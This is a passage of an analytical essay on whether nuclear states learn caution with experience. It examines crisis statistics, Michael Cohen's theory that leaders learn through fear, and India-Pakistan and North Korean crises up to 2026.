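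This result depends heavily on counting India and Pakistan from 1998. Bailo and Goldsmith, following earlier datasets, count India from 1988 and Pakistan from 1990. By that count, Kargil and the standoff come in India's eleventh and thirteenth years and Pakistan's ninth and eleventh. The last row of the table below counts India from its 1974 test.

| Starting dates | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | After year 20 |
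|---|---|---|---|
| India 1998, Pakistan 1998 | 11 crises (11 per 100 years) | 6 (7) | 5 (2) |
| India 1988, Pakistan 1990 | 8 (8) | 9 (10) | 5 (2) |
| India 1974, Pakistan 1990 | 8 (8) | 7 (8) | 7 (2) |

With the 1998 dates, the first decade is clearly the worst. With the dates Bailo and Goldsmith use, the peak moves to the second decade, and with India's 1974 date, the first two decades are about equal. An earlier starting date should also bring earlier crises into the count. Adding the Kashmir crisis of 1990 to the middle row would give the first two decades the same rate. The claim that a nuclear state is most dangerous in its first ten years therefore does not hold when the starting dates of just two countries are changed.

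The crisis rate in a state's first twenty years with nuclear weapons is about four to six times the later rate, whichever dates we use. Leaving out the Falklands and Angola, where nuclear weapons played little part, barely changes this. But the 22 entries come from only 17 separate crises, since some count for two states, and someone else might choose a different list.

Either learning or vulnerable weapons could explain why a nuclear state's first twenty years are dangerous. The median nuclear state took about sixteen years to field a hardened or mobile delivery system, so its arsenal became harder to destroy shortly before crises became rarer. Yet *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports the stability–instability paradox with a model in which secure arsenals make conventional war much more likely. If Trager is right, the survivability of older arsenals cannot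 explain the decline in the table, and learning becomes a somewhat better explanation.

A new nuclear state can also have an early crisis that inexperience did not cause. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that Pakistan's young arsenal drove neither its decision to start the Kargil war nor India's response. On this account, both governments acted for conventional military and political reasons. Kargil would still appear in the first column under the 1998 dates, but it would not be evidence that new nuclear states are reckless.

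### Ten states and one calendar

More advanced methods cannot make up for the small number of nuclear states. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of observations, but only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons. Repeated observations of the same country are not independent evidence, because its geography, enemies and political system change slowly. Moving the starting dates of two states changed the pattern in the crisis table and could presumably change a regression too.

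A state's nuclear experience also rises by one year with every calendar year. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had 46 years of nuclear experience, the Soviet Union 42, Britain 39, France 31 and China 27. In the data, the calm that followed among these states is therefore associated with long experience, though the end of the Cold War would have calmed them at any age. Researchers can try to separate experience from the influence of the period by comparing states of different nuclear ages in the same year, such as Pakistan and France in 1999. But these two states differ in so many other ways that a difference in their conduct is weak evidence about the effect of experience. It would be better to compare a new nuclear state entering a calm period with an old one entering a dangerous period, though there are very few such cases.

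Researchers must also decide what counts as a crisis. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, name three problems: which cases to include, how the cases came about, and what would have happened otherwise. The second matters a great deal for studying experience. If experienced leaders avoid the crises they could easily control, the remaining crises will be unusually hard, and older nuclear states might look reckless in a study of crises even though they had become more careful. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, use a much stricter definition than most. They argue that not every crisis involving a nuclear state is a nuclear crisis, and find that states have used nuclear threats to demand a change in the status quo only ten times since 1945, in nine cases, which is too few to estimate how threats change with experience.

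No two states have fought a nuclear war against each other, so no study can measure the outcome that matters most. Even direct conventional wars between nuclear states are rare. *Risking Nuclear Escalation*, a monograph from the Association of the United States Army, could draw on only two, the Sino-Soviet fighting of 1969 and Kargil. Researchers therefore study disputes and assume that fewer or milder disputes mean a lower risk of nuclear war. That seems reasonable, but the risk could grow while disputes decline, for example if two rivals clashed less often but kept more weapons ready to fire.

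The historian Francis Gavin concludes from problems like these that scholars should study documents instead of numbers. Two scholars whose work he criticized replied on Good Authority that he underrates quantitative analysis. For the learning hypothesis, statistics are useful mainly for checking whether nuclear states' behaviour changes as they age, because a historian who picks a few famous crises can easily find a trend that the other cases do not support. Statistics cannot show why behaviour changes, which requires evidence about individual leaders.

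## Whether leaders learn caution through fear, 1956–2023

In Horowitz's data, nuclear states appear to become less likely to answer a challenge with force as they age, but the data don't explain why. The political scientist Michael Cohen has developed the fullest explanation, in several articles and a 2017 book. He thinks that leaders with new nuclear weapons tend to overrate what nuclear threats can achieve, and that they stop making such threats only after a crisis in which they expect nuclear war within days. If he is right, leaders learn much less caution from studying other leaders' crises than from going through one themselves.

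### From confidence to fear

Cohen starts from the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so someone who has just watched news of a plane crash tends to overestimate the danger of flying.

In his 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*, Cohen traces three errors to this shortcut. Leaders assume that weapons with enormous destructive power must also have enormous coercive power. When an opponent gives way after a threat, they attribute this to the threat. They also overestimate the chance that the next threat will work, because they remember their own threats better than the other circumstances of a crisis.

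Khrushchev's belief that his rocket threat had ended the Suez crisis fits this well. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, quotes Khrushchev's son Sergei as saying his father learned that merely mentioning nuclear missiles "had a powerful effect". But Cohen (2013), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, cites a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that found nuclear threats meant to change the status quo succeeded in only about 20 percent of cases, a lower rate than conventional threats.

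A leader who overrates nuclear threats keeps making them until one leads to a crisis. Cohen uses "fear" to mean that the leader then "genuinely expects nuclear escalation and massive destruction within hours or days". Kang quotes this definition in *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, a review of Cohen's book. A general respect for the bomb is not enough to make a leader cautious, since Khrushchev knew what it could do and still made nuclear threats for years. After a real scare, the danger is vivid and easy to recall, so the leader avoids any policy that might bring it back, such as ultimatums and land grabs.

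Cohen has given different accounts of what the fear changes. In the dissertation, fear makes leaders think a nuclear threat is more likely to escalate out of control. In the 2013 article, he doubts that leaders revise this estimate and says only that they avoid the risk. The difference matters because a leader who is simply too frightened to try again has not learned in Levy's sense, and might try again once the fear wears off.

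The psychological evidence comes mainly from experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner. People who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the attacks of 11 September 2001, took fewer risks than people who had not. The effect was much weaker in people who thought they had no control or complete control over the source of the fear than in those who thought they had partial control.

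The effects of fear in these experiments fade within hours at most, because ethics rules forbid researchers to frighten people badly. Cohen argues that fear of nuclear war should last far longer, and points to research in which very intense fear caused lifelong psychological conditions. This is plausible, but the experiments can't show that a frightened leader will stay cautious for years.

Cohen uses the control condition to explain Fidel Castro's behavior in the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Castro expected an American invasion within 24 to 72 hours, and he wrote to Khrushchev urging him to answer an invasion with a nuclear strike. Castro had no authority over the Soviet missiles, so in Cohen's view he was afraid but had no reason to hold back. The experiments support only part of this explanation, since they found that fear has little effect on people who feel no control, not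 that it makes them reckless. Castro's ideology may explain his letter just as well.

Cohen therefore warns Washington against provoking a crisis to frighten a new nuclear state into caution. If Kim Jong Un believed that an attack on his regime was coming whatever he did, he might use his weapons while he still had them.

### Testing the theory against six leaders

Cohen compares his theory with two others in which leaders learn more rationally. In one, based on Waltz, leaders study earlier nuclear states and behave with restraint from the start. In the other, they make threats at first to show their resolve, then stop once the opponent does something costly to show its own. In Cohen's theory, the threats continue despite such signals until the leader becomes afraid.

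*When Proliferation Causes Peace* (Cohen, 2017) studies the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1962 and Pakistan from 1998 to 2002 in depth, and four other leaders more briefly. The last column of the table below lists conduct that would have been hard to reconcile with the theory.

| Leader | Signs of fear | What would have counted against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, 1956–62 | His own statements during and after the Cuban crisis | Giving up nuclear threats after Berlin, or issuing new ones after Cuba |
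| Musharraf, 1998–2002 | Sleepless nights at the end of May 2002; his speeches | Giving up on Kashmir after Kargil, or renewing nuclear threats after May 2002 |
| Kennedy, early 1960s | His private estimate of the odds of war | New nuclear brinkmanship in 1963 |
| Vajpayee, 1999–2003 | Indirect: his adviser expected a Pakistani nuclear threat | Another march to the border after 2002 |
| Nixon, 1969–74 | He was out of office during the Cuban crisis | Restraint in 1969, before any nuclear crisis of his own as president |
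| Mao, 1969–70 | He left Beijing; no direct statement | Further attacks on Soviet troops |

Kang reports that Cohen divides each case into stages, which lets Cohen check whether and when a leader's policy changed. The explanation based on Waltz fails because these leaders did make threats or use force. The signalling explanation accounts for the first threats but not for why leaders persisted after their opponents had shown resolve.

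Khrushchev is the best case for the idea that leaders learn caution through fear. Cohen searched Soviet archival material and the historical literature and found no sign that Khrushchev feared imminent nuclear war before 24 October 1962. On 25 October, Khrushchev told colleagues that they had "started out and then got afraid". On 30 October, he told the president of Czechoslovakia that they had truly been on the verge of war. In December, he told an American visitor, Norman Cousins, that it would have been insane not to be scared. The later remarks are weaker evidence because by then he had to justify his retreat, and fear of a catastrophe made it look wise.

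Khrushchev's conduct changed too. According to Cohen, he did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, issued no more ultimatums over Berlin and made concessions in the test ban talks. But he was in power for only two more years, which is too short a time to establish that the change was permanent. He had also dropped his Berlin deadlines in 1959 and 1961 without fearing imminent war. So a leader can retreat from a particular threat without fear, even if he soon makes another.

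The evidence about Pervez Musharraf is thinner. Cohen interviewed him and reports that he "hardly slept" on 30 and 31 May 2002 because he feared nuclear war. On 1 June Musharraf warned in public against miscalculation, and a year later he told *The Washington Post* that there would be no war because both countries' leaders knew its hazards. Cohen finds no such remarks after Kargil or after the attack on India's parliament. By his count of newspaper articles, Pakistani papers gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May 2002 as in December 2001, but this is a measure of public alarm and offers little evidence of what Musharraf felt. On 17 June Musharraf said that Pakistan had been compelled to show in May that it did not bluff, which sounds more like pride than fear.

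Violence in Kashmir fell after 2001. Cohen gives about 30 deaths in 1988, nearly 2,000 in 1992 and more than 4,500 by 2001, then a steady decline almost to the earlier level by 2012. Musharraf also authorized secret talks with India that may have come close to a settlement.

Mao's case supports the theory's claim that fear makes leaders cautious better than its claim that the bomb first makes them bold. In August 1969 he said that China's leaders should not all gather in Beijing, because a single atomic bomb could kill many of them. The 2013 article concedes that there is no direct evidence he personally feared imminent nuclear war, though the 2015 article treats it as established. The larger difficulty for the theory is that scholars disagree about whether the bomb had made him bold. Cohen thinks that it encouraged China to respond more forcefully to Soviet patrols, while Gerson finds that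 it had little influence on the decision to fight.

It is also unclear why Mao would have felt he had any control. He expected Moscow to launch a surprise attack, and Cohen's advice on North Korea assumes that a leader in this position feels almost no control. Cohen reasons that Khrushchev, Mao and Musharraf each held supreme power at home and so must have believed they had some influence over whether war came. But Kim also held supreme power at home in 2013. Unless researchers can find out what a leader believed at the time, they may assume that the leaders who became cautious had felt in control and that the others had not.

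Kennedy's record supports a narrow version of the theory. He avoided new confrontations with Moscow, but within months he was asking how to stop the Chinese bomb by force. The dissertation's broader claim is that fear also leads to more cautious choices in unrelated areas of foreign policy. Kennedy's interest in attacking China counts against that claim.

### An optimistic pessimism

Pessimists about the spread of nuclear weapons usually warn that rivals may launch preventive attacks, small arsenals may tempt an enemy to strike first, careless organizations may cause accidents, and leaders may become aggressive. Cohen accepts only the last as a serious cause of conflict, and thinks this aggression fades with experience. He calls his position "an optimistic pessimism".

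He argues that the few countries whose nuclear facilities were bombed in preventive attacks would have been attacked anyway, and that the strikes did not grow into larger wars. He expects vulnerable arsenals to be safer than they look because an attacker can't be sure of finding every weapon. He thinks accidents are most dangerous during a crisis, and that leaders who try to change the status quo are the main cause of such crises.

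The argument about accidents is the strongest of these. The downing of Anderson's U-2 was so dangerous because it happened during a confrontation, whereas India's stray missile in 2022 came down in a fairly calm year. But the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came outside any comparable crisis and still alarmed senior officials. Cohen's claim about preventive attacks looks weaker since June 2025, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. It very probably would not have bombed Iran that month if Iran had had no nuclear programme.

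The time limit also depends on when the count starts. Cohen counts the Soviet Union from 1959, when he thinks it could first reliably hit the United States with missiles, and Pakistan from about 1990. By that count, Khrushchev took more than three years to become cautious, Mao five and Pakistan twelve. If the count for Pakistan starts with its 1998 tests, where the book's case study begins, it took four years.

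Cohen's theory covers only new nuclear states that are dissatisfied with the status quo and try to change it, so he does not claim that every nuclear state needs a crisis to learn caution. He is unsure that fear played any part in the early American, British and French cases, and finds Israel and South Africa hard to classify. A satisfied state might be careful from the start, which is consistent with few of the smaller nuclear states having had a crisis like the Cuban one. The narrower scope makes the theory more believable but leaves only three main examples.

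### Defeat and outside pressure

A leader may stop making threats because they failed. Khrushchev had to remove his missiles from Cuba publicly, and he now knew that Kennedy would risk war over them. Cohen replies that earlier failures had not stopped Khrushchev. He issued a second Berlin ultimatum after the first got him nothing, and Pakistan kept supporting militants after its defeat at Kargil. This is a good answer, though Cuba was a much bigger humiliation than Berlin. A leader might ignore two small failures and learn from a large one even if fear played no part.

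Cohen also considers whether the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan stopped their challenges because their opponents' defences had improved. He replies that no defence could have prevented Khrushchev from issuing another ultimatum or Pakistan from sending more fighters across the mountains of Kashmir. The balance of forces had hardly changed by the time the challenges ended.

Outside pressure is a more serious rival explanation in Pakistan's case. After September 2001 the United States wanted Musharraf to restrain the militants, and Cohen admits that this pressure coincided with the fear. He doubts that it was decisive, because Pakistan handed no militants over to India and released many of those it had arrested. But the releases are also evidence against a deep change in Musharraf's thinking. They suggest that he was trying to avoid a war while keeping the militants available, which would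 be simple learning at most.

### Whether the lesson leaves with the leader

If fear teaches only the person who feels it, a state could become dangerous again with each new leader. Cohen (2018), in *Fear and loathing*, concludes from the cases of Khrushchev and Mao that fear moderates leaders "and their successors". Cohen reasons that authoritarian governments choose their leaders from a small group, so a successor has probably been through the same crisis.

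The Soviet record supports this only in part. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin both sat on the Presidium in October 1962, and in 1973 Brezhnev chose not to respond to the American nuclear alert with one of his own. But in 1969 both men led the government that hinted at a nuclear attack on China. They may have felt safe doing so because China could hardly hit back. In that case, they had learned from the Cuban crisis to be cautious toward the United States, but not about nuclear threats in general.

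Democracies replace their leaders more often and from a wider group. Lyndon Johnson attended Kennedy's meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, while Nixon was a private citizen. *Nuclear Coercion and the Proliferation Dilemma*, a doctoral dissertation at UCLA, finds that Johnson generally avoided nuclear threats, whereas Eisenhower and Nixon were more willing to make them in similar circumstances. This is to be expected if caution depends on first-hand experience of a crisis. The dissertation explains it differently, arguing that American leaders learned how destructive nuclear weapons were but often failed to learn what harm their threats did, above all by encouraging other countries to build the bomb.

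The timing of Pakistan's change of leader is awkward for the theory. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, and the Mumbai attacks followed in November. Cohen suggests that Lashkar-e-Taiba may have taken over and enlarged what the Pakistani army had planned as a much smaller operation. If so, part of the army was still willing to attack India six years after the scare. Institutions can also draw quite different lessons from a crisis than their leaders do. While Vajpayee moved toward a ceasefire in 2003, Indian officers were working out how to invade Pakistan faster in a future crisis.

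Rules and procedures such as the hotline could preserve part of what a frightened leader learned, but they would not stop a later leader who had never been afraid from starting a crisis.

### When fear makes a crisis worse

In a 2023 study of nuclear brinkmanship, Pauly and McDermott argue that fear or anger may push leaders into an escalation they had not planned, and that people differ greatly in how well they control such emotions. The study begins with Thomas Schelling's picture of two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing near the edge. Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders in such a crisis usually still have a choice, whereas most theorists have attributed the danger to accidents that take the decision out of leaders' hands.

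On this view, the crisis that teaches one leader caution could lead another to start a war. Every leader in Cohen's sample got through his crisis without using nuclear weapons, so the sample can't show how often fear has the opposite effect. Kang also objects that Cohen does not explain how an opponent's actions frighten a leader, or what part intelligence services, the military and the media play. Leaders can only be frightened by dangers they hear about, and the reports that frighten them may be wrong. In 1962, they did not hear about the argument aboard B-59.

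Goulart (2023), in *Nuclear Strategy and Traumatic Events*, found some statistical evidence that setbacks make nuclear rivals more aggressive. The study covered four kinds of setback: severe sanctions, an unsatisfactory outcome in a major crisis, loss of territory and the end of certain alliances. After most of these, a state became more likely to start a militarized dispute with another state if both had nuclear weapons, and less likely otherwise. Goulart attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to take bigger risks to avoid or recover a loss.

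A leader can suffer these setbacks without expecting nuclear war within hours, so the result doesn't refute Cohen. It does suggest that fear during a crisis can make a leader more cautious, while defeat can have the opposite effect. Khrushchev was afraid in October 1962, but Kennedy's concessions also made Khrushchev's loss smaller than it looked. A leader who gained nothing from a similar crisis might be more inclined to try again.

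### A lasting sense of power

Caleb Pomeroy, a political scientist, expects having the bomb to affect leaders for much longer than Cohen does. *How the Bomb Shapes Leaders*, a memo Pomeroy wrote for an October 2023 seminar of Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows, draws on psychological research on power. People who feel powerful tend to be more confident and aggressive and to rely on intuition, while those who feel weak tend to be more hesitant and thoughtful. Pomeroy predicts that nuclear weapons give leaders a sense of power and a little more prestige, but don't make them feel safer. The sense of power can return whenever nuclear weapons come up, so it may last beyond a state's first years with them.

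He tested this on American foreign policy documents from the Truman to the Reagan administrations, using a computer model that places words close together if writers use them in similar contexts. Words suggesting power, such as "control" and "stronger", were more closely associated with nuclear weapons than with conventional ones. Words suggesting prestige were also more closely associated with nuclear weapons, but only slightly, and words suggesting security showed no difference.

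The results are preliminary. Pomeroy notes that officials discuss nuclear and conventional weapons in different situations, which may explain the difference. His list of power words includes forms of "able" and "capable", which officials might use simply to describe what a weapon can do. The documents come from one country, and the test measures language rather than conduct. Comparing documents from before and after October 1962 would test his disagreement with Cohen more directly, since a lasting sense of power should appear in both periods.

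The two theories may describe different relationships. Cohen's main cases are confrontations between nuclear-armed rivals, where a leader has something to fear, while Pomeroy is mainly interested in how nuclear states treat countries without the bomb. A state's leaders could fear a nuclear-armed rival for decades and still feel powerful enough to attack a weaker neighbour. The Soviet Union did not repeat the risk it took against the United States in Cuba, but it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979.

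## Later crises and the case against the hypothesis, 2006–2026

India and Pakistan completed ten years as declared nuclear powers in 2008, and North Korea did so in 2016. If the learning hypothesis is right, all three should have become noticeably more careful after that. Instead, India and Pakistan fought in 2016, 2019 and 2025, with deeper strikes and more powerful weapons each time. North Korea has made no attack on the South as deadly as those of 2010, but in 2022 it passed a law allowing first use of nuclear weapons in a wide range of circumstances.

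### From border raids to missile strikes

On 18 September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. Narendra Modi, who had become prime minister in 2014 promising a tougher foreign policy, wanted a response that voters could see. According to Sood, the army's northern commander had already trained teams for raids across the Line of Control. On the night of 28 September five teams crossed it along a front of more than 150 kilometres, attacked places where militants gathered before entering India, and returned before dawn. India had made such raids before without announcing them, but this time it told the Pakistani army and then the press. Pakistan denied that there had been a raid, which spared its leaders the pressure to retaliate.

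In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama, also in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot. Narang and Sagan note that no nuclear state had ever bombed the undisputed territory of another. Pakistani aircraft struck back across the Line of Control the next morning, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot in the air battle. A Pakistani military spokesman pointedly mentioned a meeting of the authority that makes the country's nuclear decisions. Bell and Miller report that India put its nuclear forces on alert and considered firing missiles at Pakistani targets.

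Each government also told Washington that the other was preparing nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that his staff needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but accepts that American diplomacy was critical. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March.

The 2025 crisis was much larger. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a tourist area in Kashmir. Witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites. Two were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland, which India had not attacked in this way since the 1971 war. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) lists several military firsts. India had never before fired cruise missiles at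 Pakistan, Pakistan had never fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and neither had used drones to do serious damage to the other.

Clary finds evidence that Pakistan shot down as many as four Indian aircraft on the first day. On 8 May Pakistan launched missiles and drones at 36 places in India, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. On 10 May India hit nine Pakistani airfields, and a ceasefire began that afternoon. In *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, Kimball and Liang (2025) call the conflict the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil.

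| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest Indian strike | A short way across the Line of Control | Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory | Cities in Punjab, and airfields across Pakistan |
| Main weapons | Special forces on foot | Fighter aircraft with bombs | Cruise and ballistic missiles, drones, artillery |
| Pakistani reply | Denied the raid | One day of air attacks | Three days of drone and missile attacks |
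| Time from first strike to end of crisis | A few hours | Nearly four days, until the pilot's return | About 87 hours |
| Nuclear signals | None | Publicized meeting; alarms passed to Washington | Reported meeting, which Pakistan denied |
| American role | None | Important | Important, though India denies it |

The hypothesis predicts the opposite trend, whichever starting date one uses. By 2016 both countries had been nuclear states for at least 18 years. A defender could answer that total deaths have fallen. Kargil killed more than 1,000 people, while Clary puts the toll for May 2025 at under 200. The 2025 fighting also lasted days instead of months. But missiles can reach a capital or a nuclear site in minutes, so a short missile exchange may carry more nuclear risk than a long infantry battle in the mountains.

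### The record since the 2025 ceasefire

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said India had only paused its operation. He called terrorism an act of war, said India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, and dismissed Pakistan's "nuclear blackmail". India's opening strikes had spared military targets since 2016, but Sood takes Modi's remarks to mean that the next ones may not.

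India has so far acted more cautiously than this speech would suggest. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than ten people, but India did not attack Pakistan. Indian leaders have long chosen which attacks to treat as international crises. *India's nuclear counter-revolution* (O'Donnell, 2019) cites research that makes this point about two bloody attacks on Mumbai. India confronted Pakistan over the 2008 attack but not over the 2006 one.

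The India-Pakistan border remained tense in 2026, though none of the following incidents grew into a military crisis. Troops exchanged small-arms fire across the Line of Control in July, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir*. The Associated Press' *Indian border guards kill 2 on border with Pakistan, raising tensions* (2026) reported that Indian guards killed two Pakistanis near the border in Punjab on 2 October. The two countries' media disagreed about whether the men had been trying to enter India. Guards shot another man dead in late November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Pakistani intruder shot dead by border security troops along Punjab border* (2026).

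Both governments seem to have concluded that they won in 2025. General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, said in August 2026 that Pakistan had asked for the ceasefire and that India had further waves of strikes ready. The Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) also reports his view that Pakistan asked because it believed its own strikes had worked. That month Pakistan's military promised a "disproportionate response" to any new attack, in a statement reprinted in Pakistan Link's *India's Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026). Rana's *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'* (2026) reports that Chauhan warned in September that new defence pacts could make Pakistan overconfident.

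Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, examines how such differences between the two sides' accounts affect what comes next. If India believes that deep strikes forced Pakistan to stop, and Pakistan believes that shooting down Indian jets restored deterrence, both have a reason to act faster and harder next time. Clary expected the costs of the conflict to make both sides more cautious in the near term, and he has been right for the first year and a half. He also expected their crises to keep growing more severe over time.

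### North Korea's first twenty years

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility. That November North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed two marines and two civilians. Both attacks came within about four years of the first test, as the hypothesis would predict.

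But North Korea had behaved at least as violently before it had the bomb. It sent commandos to kill South Korea's president in 1968, shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people aboard in 1969, and blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing 115. The 2010 attacks are therefore poor evidence that nuclear weapons emboldened it. South Korea's response may have been the more dangerous part of the crisis. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary at the time, later wrote that South Korea's first plan for retaliation seemed disproportionately aggressive and that the United States argued for restraint.

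In 2017 North Korea tested intercontinental missiles for the first time and exploded its most powerful bomb. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", and North Korea announced a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. Kim Jong Un then postponed the plan. In late November, after another long-range test, he declared his nuclear force complete. He met Trump in Singapore the following June.

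Under Michael Cohen's theory, fear would explain this change. A little evidence supports that: the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Kim told Pompeo the two countries had been very close to war. But Kim had also just acquired the weapon he wanted, and international sanctions were hurting his economy. He could negotiate at little risk, and he did not give up his arsenal. Talks failed in Hanoi in February 2019, and he resumed missile tests that spring.

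In January 2018, while the United States and North Korea were still close to a confrontation, Hawaii's emergency service mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile. Narang and Sagan give three reasons why the American government did not overreact: other warning systems showed no missile, the operators quickly admitted their mistake, and nobody in Washington expected an attack. They ask what would have happened if the same false alarm had occurred in Pyongyang. North Korea had poor radar and no warning satellites, its officials could be executed for admitting an error, and its leaders feared an American first strike. False alarms may therefore make a young arsenal dangerous even under a cautious leader.

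North Korea's law of September 2022 increases the danger. It gives Kim sole command of the nuclear forces. Although it describes nuclear weapons as a last resort, it allows their use if an attack on the leadership or on important strategic sites appears imminent, or to keep a war from spreading or dragging on. It also requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. An earlier law, from 2013, dealt mainly with repelling and retaliating against an attack by a hostile nuclear state.

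The new law is close to what Bell and Miller expected. They argued that North Korea, with a small arsenal and much weaker conventional forces than its enemies, would prepare to use nuclear weapons first and would give commanders the authority to do so in some situations. An advocate of the hypothesis would instead expect a gradual move toward a force meant only for retaliation. North Korea's use of conventional force has nevertheless been less deadly since 2010. The reason could be learned caution, or it could be that South Korea loosened its rules for returning fire after the shelling of Yeonpyeong and promised to hit back harder.

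### What Pyongyang took from Iraq and Libya

North Korea's clearest lesson came from other countries' experience. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein, who had no nuclear weapons. Later that year the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Bell and Miller conclude that, if such public statements are sincere, North Korean officials learned that nuclear weapons would protect them and that disarmament could destroy them.

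This shows that a new nuclear state can learn from other countries' disasters. But the lesson is about the value of having the bomb, not how to handle it safely. It may not have changed many minds either. North Korea had been working on nuclear weapons for years and had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. The fates of Saddam and Qaddafi probably strengthened its leaders' existing belief in the bomb's value. Even so, those examples make it harder to persuade Pyongyang to disarm, and the bombing of Iran in June 2025 has presumably had the same effect.

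### Why experience might not bring restraint

Bell and Miller had already questioned the statistical evidence on nuclear weapons and conflict. In their 2022 chapter, *The Limits of Nuclear Learning in the New Nuclear Age*, they give three reasons to doubt that experience makes nuclear states restrained.

The first argument is that states learn poorly and have little reason to do better. Waltz thought that international competition teaches states to behave sensibly, because those that do not may fail to survive. Bell and Miller reply that hardly any state has disappeared through conquest since 1945. Nuclear weapons weaken the pressure further, because a government that is safe from invasion can survive its own mistakes. The organizations in charge of the weapons also have trouble learning, because armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking their reasoning.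 This argument seems right about strategy but less so about equipment, since engineers eventually made American warheads much safer.

Their second reason is that states may learn aggressive lessons from experience as easily as cautious ones. North Korea could reasonably conclude that its weapons have won it diplomatic concessions and strained the alliance between Washington and Seoul. The United States could conclude from the Cold War that arms racing helped it win. A powerful country may not even want a stable relationship with its rival, because stability would limit what it can do.

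Finally, they argue that one state can exploit another's restraint. Their example is India, which at first kept a small nuclear force meant only for retaliation. Pakistan used its own weapons to deter India from responding to attacks, so Indian officials came to see their restraint as a weakness.

According to research by Clary and Vipin Narang that Bell and Miller cite, the 2008 Mumbai attack led some Indian officials to consider a force that could destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons before Pakistan fired them. India has since built more accurate missiles, invested in missile defence and kept part of its arsenal fully assembled. These steps might make Pakistan's nuclear threats less effective, but they give Pakistan a stronger reason to fire early in a crisis. India's arsenal grew from between 25 and 40 warheads in 2000 to about 150 in 2020, while Pakistan's grew from fewer than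 20 to about 160.

O'Donnell reaches a similar conclusion about India alone. He argues that Indian policymakers have learned from their experience since 1998, but have moved toward flexible response and escalation dominance rather than restraint. Flexible response means having a range of military options between doing nothing and massive retaliation. Escalation dominance means being stronger than the enemy at each level of fighting, so that the enemy gains nothing by escalating.

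O'Donnell points to the danger at sea during the 2019 crisis, when India sent out a submarine armed with nuclear missiles and, by one Indian press account, its navy hunted for a Pakistani submarine for 21 days. Pakistan was developing a nuclear missile for its submarines, so an Indian captain in a future crisis might unintentionally attack part of Pakistan's nuclear force. O'Donnell also finds that India's behaviour resembles that of other nuclear states, which makes it hard to dismiss India as an exception.

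The fighting in 2025 fits these arguments, which all three scholars made beforehand. But learning may not explain India's boldness, just as Bell and Miller doubt that it explains other states' caution. Modi faced an election within weeks of the Pulwama bombing. Clary notes that several of the weapons used in 2025 were not available to either side in 2019, so India may have struck farther partly because it now had the means. India still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although its defence minister said in 2019 that this might depend on circumstances. Sood maintains that India sees nuclear weapons only as a deterrent to nuclear threats.

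### Why no crisis became nuclear

India and Pakistan have gone through six serious crises since their 1998 tests, and neither has used a nuclear weapon. Sood thinks their leaders have managed escalation fairly skilfully and that Western commentators exaggerate the danger. In May 2025 India told Pakistan's military after the first strikes that it had attacked only terrorist sites and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated. Clary found no evidence that either side sent a piloted aircraft into the other's airspace. The two countries made almost no open nuclear threats, even though the fighting was heavier than in 2019, and the hypothesis does predict this kind of restraint.

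Nuclear deterrence is probably the main reason neither country planned a full-scale war, but it explains the smaller limits less convincingly. Clary argues that aircraft did not cross the border because of the air defences on both sides, which would have been just as dangerous without nuclear weapons.

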